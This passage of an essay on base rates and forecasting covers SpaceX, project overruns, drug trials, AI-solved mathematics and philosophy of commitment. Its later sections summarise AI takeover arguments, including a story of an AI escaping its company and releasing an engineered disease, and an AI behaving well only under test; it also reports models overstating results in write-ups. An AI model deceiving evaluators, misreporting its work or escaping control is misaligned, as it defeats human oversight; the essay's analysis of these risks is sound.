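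The order of these results is modest evidence that SpaceX was learning, since a random order would put the two successes last only one time in ten. In IEEE Spectrum's *Risky Business*, Elon Musk, the company's founder, argued that one success in four flights didn't mean a 25 percent success rate, because in principle every future rocket should work if SpaceX built it the same way. The record of another rocket, Pegasus, suggests otherwise. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *All Eyes on Falcon 9*, it flew well on its first launch in 1990, but fell short of its planned orbit on the second and failed completely three times in its first 14 launches.

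SpaceX also benefited from being able to try again. If each launch had a 40 percent chance of success, a company that could afford four launches would have an 87 percent chance of reaching orbit at least once with the same rocket. Before the third flight, Musk had put more than a third of his fortune, estimated at over $300 million, into the company, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Third Time's the Charm*.

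It is unclear how many more failures SpaceX could have survived. Musk told IEEE Spectrum that he had promised his staff a fifth flight if the fourth failed, and a sixth if the fifth did. But in Teslarati's *SpaceX would not exist if this crucial early launch failed, Musk says*, he agrees that the company would not have survived if the fourth flight had failed. He may have meant the promise but lacked the money to keep it. In that case, one faulty part could have added SpaceX to the list of failed rocket companies, even with the same founder and engineers.

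Musk has since said that he initially gave SpaceX less than a 10 percent chance of success, according to The Executive Brief's *Elon Musk gave SpaceX under 10% odds*. People may remember their early odds as longer than they were, especially after a success. If he remembers correctly, the most famous founder to defy the record started with a forecast a sceptic could have accepted. He was much more hopeful about individual launches. Before SpaceX's third flight, he told SpaceNews and other reporters that it had an 85 to 90 percent chance of success, but it failed. He gave the first flight of the larger Falcon 9 about a 75 percent chance, and it reached orbit.

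SpaceX looks less exceptional beside other private companies that tried to build orbital rockets around the same time. Beal Aerospace closed in 2000 and Rotary Rocket in 2001. Kistler Aerospace went bankrupt in 2003, and its successor won a NASA agreement alongside SpaceX in 2006 but lost it the next year after failing to raise enough private money. None of these three attempted an orbital launch. If each of the four companies had a 10 percent chance, there was a 34 percent chance that at least one would succeed, so SpaceX's success is compatible with Musk's low estimate. But four is a small group, and it leaves out Orbital Sciences, which built the Pegasus rocket, as well as companies that closed before many people had heard of them.

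The banker Andrew Beal also paid for his own rocket company, so having a rich founder doesn't explain the difference by itself. He closed the company, complaining that private firms couldn't compete with government-subsidised rockets. SpaceX, by contrast, had support from the US military, including the use of a launch site in the Marshall Islands.

SpaceX also started with an easier problem. Rotary and Kistler planned reusable vehicles from the beginning, and Beal was developing a very large rocket. Falcon 1 was small, and Musk told IEEE Spectrum that reusability was hard and would come later. A small rocket was also cheap enough for SpaceX to lose three of them. Reaching orbit was still very difficult, and SpaceX managed it when the others didn't. Its later record with the Falcon 9, hundreds of launches with nearly all of them successful, is better evidence of its execution.

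### Solar farms, dams and reactors

In Flyvbjerg's cost data, wind farms went only 12 percent over budget on average and solar farms did better, while hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants had some of the largest overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the gap to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other but only weakly on anything outside, so a fault in one module tends to stay there. Builders join solar cells into panels, panels into arrays and arrays into farms. They repeat the same steps thousands of times and can apply what they learn from one panel to the next.

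The theory draws on a pattern known as Wright's law. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for the next one fell by 20 percent. After *n* doublings, the cost is

starting cost × 0.8^*n*

Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that solar panels have the same 20 percent learning rate, that production doubles about every three years, and that costs fell 90 percent over the past decade. These figures are inconsistent. Ten years would include just over three doublings, which would cut costs by about 52 percent, and a 90 percent cut takes about ten doublings. Either production doubled much faster, or something besides learning, such as subsidies or cheaper materials, also lowered the price.

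Learning also explains falling costs better than it explains accurate budgets. A technology can get cheaper every year while its projects still go over budget, if planners expect prices to fall faster. But falling prices could make solar budgets look more accurate than they were. A 90 percent fall over ten years is about 21 percent a year, so a developer who budgeted at today's prices and bought the panels a year later would save about a fifth of their cost, which could hide overruns elsewhere on the site.

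To test the theory, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared four types of project they classed as modular (solar, wind, transmission lines and pipelines) with the other 19 types. The modular projects went over budget by 12 percent on average and the rest by 54 percent. But the study had no measure of modularity, and the four types classed as modular were the four with the smallest overruns. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects. Roads (15 percent) and fossil-fuel power plants (18 percent) had overruns nearly as small, though they were not classed as modular. More than half of the projects in the other group are IT projects, and without them that group's average overrun falls to about 34 percent.

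Fossil-fuel plants are a problem for the theory because they are large and complicated, yet their overruns are much closer to wind farms' than to nuclear plants'. Long experience with a familiar technology may matter as much as small modules. Nuclear plants also face unusual safety demands. As Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* explains, each nuclear plant is complicated in its own way and has to be close to perfect from the start. A solar builder can replace a faulty panel while the rest of the farm produces electricity, so mistakes on a solar farm are much cheaper to correct.

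Building more reactors hasn't generally made them cheaper, even in China, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues say has tried harder than any other country. They blame custom designs, which leave builders less to repeat. Stricter safety rules could also keep costs from falling, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the overruns alone.

The gap in cost overruns between wind and solar projects and other power projects is probably real. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a database of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries, assembled by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues. More than three-quarters of the projects went over budget, but wind and solar did much better than the rest.

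A government that builds a solar farm instead of a reactor has mainly switched to an easier problem. A fairer test of modularity would keep the task the same and change only the method. Madrid's metro comes closer, since passengers need much the same thing from any underground railway. According to Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg credits the metro's strictly modular approach with halving its costs. That would be better execution, unless the ground, wages or rules in Madrid were also unusually favourable.

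### Is choosing the right task an ability?

One objection is that this separation of execution from choice is artificial. Patients want a treatment that works and don't care whether a company rescued a poor candidate or started with a better one. Choosing what to attempt is also one way an optimizer can get the outcome it wants.

Drug research strongly supports this objection. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues studied how well the tests that companies use to choose candidates predict which drugs will help people, measured by the correlation between test scores and the drugs' usefulness. Raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve the chance of picking a good drug by more than testing ten times as many candidates would. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and both scores and usefulness follow bell curves. A candidate whose score just reaches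 the top 0.1 percent has an 18 percent chance of being good if the correlation is 0.5, and a 28 percent chance if it is 0.6.

Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. Scannell and colleagues report that this was more productive than the tests companies ran on about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The companies had far more powerful equipment, but their tests were worse at predicting which compounds would cure an infection.

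Choosing well therefore counts as optimization power, provided the agent still gets what it wanted. A company could raise its success rate by developing only minor variations on existing drugs, but few patients would benefit. PharmaTimes cautions that stricter selection could also leave less room for lucky discoveries like Viagra, and cites an estimate that luck contributed to 24 percent of the drugs on the market. A fair comparison would consider both how often a company's drugs succeed and how much good they do for the money it spends.

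The distinction between choosing a project and executing it still matters to a forecaster. A record of choosing well is a reason to expect good results when an agent can choose again, but it is much weaker evidence about a project that someone else has assigned. For example, a government that has to store nuclear waste can't build a solar farm instead, even if solar farms are more likely to stay within budget.

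## Do AI systems escape the historical record?

Mathematicians have an unusually clear record of failure, because they know which famous problems are open and how long people have been trying to solve them. By 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. By Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of thumb, something that has failed *n* times in a row has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time. If each year counts as one attempt, the hypothesis had a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in 2026.

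It was solved that November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

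A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991, and humans had settled only the two-dimensional case, according to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* (Dir.bg, 2026). The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space one needs to point a needle in every direction, and human mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025, after five decades of attempts.

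These failures are hard to blame on a lack of effort. In Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023), Shaoming Guo estimates that nearly half the specialists he knew in the field had worked on Kakeya and related problems. With that many people looking, someone would have found an easy proof quickly. The record was good evidence that the problems were very hard for people, but much weaker evidence of how hard they would be for an optimizer with different strengths.

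Some of the other records were weaker evidence than their length suggested. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that the mathematician Thomas Bloom noticed that most people who had worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true. They had spent decades trying to prove a false statement, so their failures revealed little about how hard it was to disprove.

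People were also close to solving some of the problems that AI solved. One of them concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer says mathematicians had agreed that it would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. On the day Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Optimization power depends on what would have happened otherwise, and if Masullo's draft is right, the hypothesis would have been proved at about the same time without Claude. But nobody has suggested that people were about to solve the hundreds of other problems that AI solved that autumn.

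*Quand l'intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (Bellal, 2026) lists several famous problems that remain open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

### Why mathematics suits AI

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that a model can learn from its mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. A reliable check also makes failed attempts nearly harmless. If a model tries to prove a theorem 20 times and succeeds once, the checker will identify the correct proof. Without a checker, someone would have 20 plausible arguments and no quick way to pick the right one. Retries help less when a model lacks a necessary idea, because it will probably lack it every time.

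Retries are often cheap as well. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers covering 372 groups of results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes result took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, a small fraction of the $6.1 billion that large companies spend on research for each new drug.

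Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but this is only a rough success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the figure may leave out minor problems that the model also solved. The figure may also be too high, because OpenAI has retracted or amended several of the papers, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

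A proof also doesn't get harder to find when rival companies race for it, whereas a founder's rivals can cut prices and a general's enemies can form an alliance. Outside events rarely doom a proof either, because the work doesn't depend on a minister's continued interest and isn't delayed by strikes.

Even in such a favourable field, a large search doesn't always produce a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that people using AI have searched roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32, beating the 2024 record of at least 29. All three came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies invented in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and one of the record holders thinks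 the question needs a new idea.

### Research and drugs

AI has done less well at inventing research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

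Training methods can be scored and proofs can be checked, so checking alone doesn't explain the difference from mathematics. But each test of a training method costs money, and a disappointing score doesn't show which part of the idea was wrong, whereas a failed step in a Lean proof shows exactly where the argument breaks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced complete papers. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively when a design had flaws,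 and were bad at backing out of dead ends. Ord had likewise suspected that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Two papers are very little evidence about a success rate. The originals were submissions to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. At that rate, two human papers would both be rejected 56 percent of the time. The very low scores and the repeated types of mistakes are more informative than the rejections, although the judges may also have preferred their own way of answering the question.

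Drugs discovered with AI have beaten the industry's success rate in Phase I trials, but not clearly in Phase II. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results for molecules from companies built around AI. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 had succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with a recent industry rate of 47 percent. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, compared with an industry rate of 28 percent. At that rate, ten ordinary drugs would produce four or more successes about 30 percent of the time.

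AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which helps in Phase I. Choosing a target that matters to the disease is harder, and mistakes in that choice show up in Phase II. In its bad years, AstraZeneca had strong results in Phase I and poor ones in Phase II, which is a reason not to read much into the early figures. If AI raised only the Phase I rate to 88 percent and left the later stages alone, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7 percent to about 12 percent. That would be very valuable, but most drugs would still fail.

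The most advanced case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for scarring of the lungs. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Insilico dosed the first Phase III patient in September 2026. Historically, about half of the drugs at that stage are approved. Better software can't shorten the time it takes to see whether patients' lungs keep working, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

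### How did the forecasters do?

Forecasters who started from the historical record did badly on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent results in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' forecast was 2.3 percent and the experts' was 8.6 percent, according to the institute's review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours the experts' forecast by nearly four to one, although the experts too had thought it very unlikely.

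The institute also asked biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when an AI would match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected it after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the study appeared in 2025. Superforecasters also gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026, according to Understanding AI. People had solved one of the seven in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4 percent a year, so the superforecasters had expected some change but greatly underestimated it.

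The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

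These results count strongly against starting a forecast from how rarely something has happened before. They count less against the outside view in general, because extending the recent trend in AI scores is also an outside view, and it would have done better than assuming that progress would slow down. Detailed knowledge did not guarantee accuracy either. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

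The misses also aren't independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of test scores, revenue and theorems will all be too low, so 20 misses may amount to one or two separate surprises. A run of fast progress also makes anyone who always predicts it look better at forecasting than they are. Company leaders may have known more than outsiders, but they also had products to sell and would probably have sounded just as hopeful if progress had stalled.

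### Do people who use AI leave their reference class?

The 2025 post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* applies the argument to people. It estimates that AI may have made successful projects ten times as valuable. A project with a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $1 million used to have an expected value of $100,000. By that estimate, success would now be worth $10 million and the expected value would be $1 million, even though nine in ten such projects still fail.

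A mathematics researcher replied that AI sped up his own work by 1.25 times at best, and asked whether anyone had seen a speed-up of five times or more. That was a fair challenge in 2025, but a year later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He also worked at Anthropic and had an internal version of the model, so someone with an ordinary subscription belongs to a different reference class.

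The factor of ten also depends on who else has the tools. If AI lets one founder build an app in a weekend, it lets thousands of others do the same, and they will compete for the same customers. Proving a theorem or curing a disease is just as valuable when other people have AI, although someone else may do it first.

The post urges people to act quickly, because AI may soon do the whole job without them. Another commenter asked why anyone should start now if the same project will be easier in 12 months. The October release in mathematics gives some support to both views. When one prompt can solve an old problem, waiting a year can save a decade of work, but the person who waited may have little left to add.

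### Could an AI take power where people have failed?

Nobody has ever taken over the whole world, although some very able people have tried to conquer large parts of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this record would not protect us from a superintelligence, an AI better than people at nearly every mental task. They expect such an AI to have goals its makers never intended and to see people as an obstacle or a source of materials. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they are more confident about the outcome, like a spectator who expects Kasparov to win at chess without knowing his moves.

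The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable copies itself out of its company's control, gets money and help from people, and eventually releases an engineered disease. The story is only an illustration, so a flaw in Sable's plan wouldn't refute the argument, since an AI smarter than its critics would presumably avoid mistakes they can spot. This also makes the argument hard to test, because the evidence has to come from something other than flaws in particular plans, such as how much greater intelligence has helped in similar contests.

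Old age, betrayal by lieutenants, shortages of soldiers, and alliances among their enemies stopped earlier conquerors. An AI doesn't age, and it could copy itself instead of recruiting. Its copies might still disagree, though probably less than ambitious generals do. An alliance of its enemies would still be a danger, especially if they had strong AI systems of their own.

A strong chess player can still lose from a bad starting position. The chess engine Stockfish lost about 90 percent of its games against an amateur when it started without its queen. An AI also starts at a disadvantage, because it has no body, legal rights or army, and people can switch off the computers it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people are already connecting AI systems to money, laboratories and one another, so an AI may not stay at a disadvantage for long.

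Any estimate of how much superior ability raises the odds is also a guess. Suppose a small group of people has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over the world. Multiplying the odds by 10,000, as an Eton and Oxford education might for a future prime minister, would give an AI a 1 percent chance. Multiplying them by a billion would make success 99.9 percent likely. Nobody has measured which multiplier is closer to the truth, and the mathematics results can't settle it, because they come from a field where nothing resists. Yudkowsky still regards the Riemann proof as a serious warning. He wrote that people had named that result in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

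The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the world limits what any intelligence can do. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from the useful products people build with it and from the slow spread of those products. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take similarly long to change most work. They also doubt that AI will far outdo trained people at forecasting political events, where chance limits accuracy, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, which people resist. They consider chess unusual because few practical tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance.

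Mathematics now looks like another task with a lot of room for improvement, which suggests that such tasks are less rare than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. People can also be wrong about where a limit lies. Hundreds of computer science papers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems, before OpenAI's models proved it false in October 2026. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes the company's warning that finding faster practical algorithms will take much more research. Still, a clinical trial takes time however clever its designers are. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits are more convincing where progress depends on waiting for people or physical processes than where the work happens entirely inside a computer.

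### Does alignment have to work the first time?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the record in the opposite way when they turn to alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend. While an AI is too weak to take over, engineers can find its faults and correct them. Once it is strong enough, a serious fault could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which no one can repair after launch, and point out that such projects often fail even when careful people run them. SpaceX didn't reach orbit until its fourth launch, so it would have failed if only the first had counted.

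One can consistently dismiss the record of human conquerors and rely on the record of human engineers, because an AI would differ greatly from Napoleon, while the people aligning it are much like earlier engineers and face some of the same pressures. Yudkowsky had told Hanson to choose comparisons this way, by asking whether the same forces are at work. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most research could reply that the engineers' record will stop applying too. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment for us would probably be dangerous already, so we would have to trust it before we knew how to make it trustworthy.

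Some engineering works the first time. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing on Apollo 10. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that there may also be a first critical attempt with AI, but objects to treating this as if nobody could learn from earlier experiments and failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more opportunities to learn, because they think people will demand that a system perform well in unimportant jobs before it gets important ones.

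An AI that can tell a test from real use might behave well only until it no longer has to, whereas the Moon was the same for the Apollo 10 rehearsal as for the landing. Suppose an AI has ten serious faults and testing finds each one independently with a probability of 90 percent. The chance of finding all ten is 35 percent, and raising the probability for each fault to 99 percent would increase it to 90 percent. But if a fault appears only when the AI is strong enough to overcome human control, tests on weaker systems will miss it however thorough they are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one fault of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting what AI systems can do and monitoring them closely would keep such a fault from causing a catastrophe.

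## Is it rational to commit to a project that will probably fail?

People who forecast their own projects partly decide how those projects turn out, because one way to fail is to give up. Suppose 20 percent of people who start a certain kind of project succeed. This could be because only a quarter keep going to the end and 80 percent of those succeed, or because 80 percent keep going and a quarter of those succeed. In the first case, most failures come from giving up, so someone certain to keep going would have an 80 percent chance of success. In the second, most failures come from something else, and the same person would have only a 25 percent chance.

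Even the 80 percent may be too high, because people often quit when a project is going badly. If the quitters had carried on, they might have succeeded less often than the people who did persist. Someone who decides to persist also has to ask whether they really will, since most people who made the same decision later quit.

### Can you believe that you will beat the statistics?

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), the philosopher Berislav Marušić imagines someone who decides to quit smoking, throws away the cigarettes and moves a dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. The smoker has read that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good. That figure leaves out people who never quit. The smoker has average willpower and no special reason to expect success, so a doctor who knew all this should expect a relapse. But if the smoker expects one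 too, the decision hardly seems serious, and there is little point in changing the reservation.

Marušić sees a conflict between two principles. The first is that we shouldn't believe something when we have evidence that it is probably false. The second is that a decision is serious only if we believe we will carry it out. He gives up the first principle, but only for actions that are up to us, meaning that we can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to us in this sense, but getting into Yale Law School isn't, because an applicant can do everything possible and still lose to stronger candidates.

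He thinks that when something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by deciding, not by predicting. Someone wondering whether to go to the park this afternoon asks whether they want to go and whether they have promised to be somewhere else. They don't reason that today is Wednesday and they go every Wednesday. The smoker can likewise conclude "I won't smoke again" from the reasons for quitting, while the doctor, who can't make that decision, has only the statistics to go on.

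Evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should follow the evidence, can object that this is wishful thinking. Marušić partly accepts the charge, calling it "licensed wishful thinking", a phrase from the philosopher David Velleman. It is licensed only when we can make the belief true by acting, so the smoker may believe they will quit but not that their lungs are healthy. We must also have good reason to act, since wanting to act isn't enough. The statistics still indicate that quitting is hard, which is a reason to prepare for the difficulty.

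He also thinks it would be worse never to decide to do what we will probably fail to do, because then many people should not resolve to learn Chinese or save up for a house. That advice also comes too late for anyone who has already committed, just as advice not to walk into a minefield comes too late for someone standing in one, for whom it may be best to stay put.

An evidentialist could reply that the smoker may decide to quit while expecting to relapse. Marušić finds this incoherent, because "I will quit, and I probably won't" sounds much like "It's raining, but I believe it isn't". Yet people do seem to commit to things without expecting to succeed. Elon Musk put much of his fortune into SpaceX even though he says he expected it to fail, and it would be strange to say he wasn't serious. Building a rocket company isn't up to one person in the way that quitting smoking is, but that is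 true of most ambitious projects.

The hardest case for Marušić is St Peter. Christ foretells that Peter will deny knowing him, and Peter insists that he won't. Marušić thinks Peter is right not to believe the prediction, even coming from God, because denying Christ is up to him. He admits that some readers will think this refutes his view. He also accepts that people who follow it must sometimes refuse to draw an obvious conclusion about themselves. That may do little harm to a smoker, but signing a contract with a large penalty for lateness could ruin a freelancer who has put off the work and missed nine of the last ten deadlines.

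### Will continued effort be enough?

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić applied the same view to running a marathon. The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul answer in *Grit* (2019) that people with difficult long-term goals usually can't tell whether success is up to them. They describe a strong student starting a PhD with full funding. Many students in her programme drop out, and she has never tried anything so demanding, so she doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough. She has still turned down a lucrative job and moved across the country to live on a small stipend, and Morton and Paul see nothing lacking in her commitment.

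Morton and Paul think that many people who give up on such goals have lost confidence that trying harder will work, though some may lack willpower. The student in their example gets a poor grade on a paper that took a lot of work, becomes depressed, misses deadlines and waits longer than she expected for her advisers' comments. Each setback is some evidence that she will fail. If she compares her prospects with those in law after each one, and switches whenever law looks better, she will probably never finish anything that takes years.

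Their solution is to let commitment change how much evidence a person needs before she changes her mind. They call this amount an evidential threshold and argue that the evidence about a long project is usually inconclusive enough for reasonable people to set the threshold at different levels. An undergraduate choosing a subject might rule out English after one disastrous paper, since physics would suit her just as well. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't convince her that she can't do it. An outside observer doesn't need the higher threshold because he doesn't have to persevere with the project.

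Suppose a novelist thinks her book has an even chance of finding a publisher, and that a book that will never find one is twice as likely to get each rejection as a book that will. Her chance falls to 33 percent after one rejection, 20 percent after two and 11 percent after three. An observer would lower their estimate after each rejection. If her threshold for changing her mind is high, she might go on believing in an even chance through the first two rejections and then drop straight to 11 percent. She still takes the first two into account, because she can use them to improve the book and they count towards her eventual change of mind.

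In this example, though, her belief is wrong after the first rejection, and someone could make money by betting against it. Morton and Paul prefer to use plain belief and don't work out how their account would apply to probabilities. People can more reasonably disagree about how strong each piece of evidence is. If the novelist thinks a rejection is only 1.2 times as likely for a book that will never be published as for one that will, her estimated chance of publication is still 37 percent after three rejections. Nobody could easily prove her wrong, since good books get rejected too.

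Morton and Paul don't think grit can excuse every kind of optimism. Evidence can become strong enough to meet any reasonable threshold for changing one's mind. Commitment also doesn't change the meaning of evidence a person already had. If an adult has often tried and failed to run a mile in ten minutes, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable to expect success.

That restriction matters a great deal for base rates, because people can often look them up before they start. The more generous treatment applies only to later setbacks, so a founder who knew from the beginning that most startups close can't take that figure less seriously after committing.

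Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, objects that Morton and Paul's account gives the most room for grit to people who thought least about the odds beforehand. Kahneman's team, for example, heard Fox's figures about a year after it started, so it could apparently demand stronger evidence than a team that had asked on the first day. Morton and Paul could reply that people should treat evidence they could easily have found as if they had known it all along, but they would have to add that to their account.

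Whether it is reasonable to persist also depends on how much a person would lose by failing. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a class and then fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student could recover. Morton and Paul suggest that people with so little to fall back on may do better to stay alert to bad news. They conclude that schools should be careful about teaching grit to disadvantaged children, because much of the research on its benefits involved people who were better off.

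### Giving up and bad luck

In his reply to them, Marušić compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. Only the student's persistence seems reasonable, and he thinks this is because her success is partly up to her. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance, either would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But the student can use the reviewers' comments to write a better paper, while the gambler's odds stay the same. On this account, a gritty person keeps looking for what to do next instead of asking about her chances. Yudkowsky similarly recommends thinking about the work and not the odds.

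These arguments apply only to failure by giving up, but the record often combines that with failure through bad luck or lack of talent. Fox's 40 percent, for example, covers every curriculum team that never finished. Suppose half of those teams gave up and the other half lost their funding. A team that was certain not to give up, but had the same risk of losing its funding as the other teams that didn't give up, would have a 75 percent chance of finishing instead of 60 percent. Marušić's argument could at most justify the team in setting aside the risk that it would give up. A drug company has even less to gain from believing in itself, because persistence can't make an ineffective compound treat the disease.

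Giving up can also be the right decision, as when a company drops a hopeless drug. Anyone who attributes every abandoned project to weakness will therefore overestimate what persistence could have achieved.

### Does optimism improve results?

Believing in success might still be useful if it made success more likely. Morton and Paul cite an experiment on spatial reasoning by the psychologists Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker. Men usually outscore women on such tests, but the gap nearly disappeared when everyone had to answer every question. The less confident participants had apparently been skipping questions they could have got right. If so, confidence affected whether they answered but made little difference to how well they reasoned. A short test is weak evidence about projects that last for years, but the Christmas shoppers who made optimistic plans also finished no earlier than the others.

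Morton and Paul think confidence is most of what a person needs in some activities, such as public speaking. But they argue that success more often depends on practice and sacrifice, and that an overconfident person is less likely to see the need for them. They therefore recommend a high threshold for responding to good news as well as bad. If the novelist gets one enthusiastic letter from an editor, she should probably keep revising.

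There is more research on perseverance itself. The psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues found that people who scored high on grit were more likely to get through the initial training at West Point, the US military academy, and did better at Ivy League universities and in the National Spelling Bee. A later review of many such studies cast doubt on the size of the effect. The results also don't show that optimism was responsible, since people can persevere out of duty or enjoyment of the work.

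Persistence can even make results worse. Morton and Paul quote a story that the psychologist Claude Steele heard from a colleague about organic chemistry at Princeton, a course in which a bad grade can ruin a student's chances of getting into medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and retake it later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students agreed. Black students more often persisted until it was too late to withdraw, and often got low grades. This is one person's recollection, but the advice was sound. The students could have dropped the course and remained just as committed to becoming doctors.

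Determination may also harm health. Researchers have found that high blood pressure and heart disease are more common among determined people who face poverty and discrimination than among equally determined people with more advantages. They call this pattern John Henryism, and Morton and Paul see it as another reason for people in such conditions not to rely on effort alone.

### Should a plan allow for your own lapses?

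The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) invented Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review on time. The second best is that he declines, so that someone else can write it, and the worst is that he accepts and keeps putting it off. He is able to write it on time, but if he accepts, he will in fact put it off.

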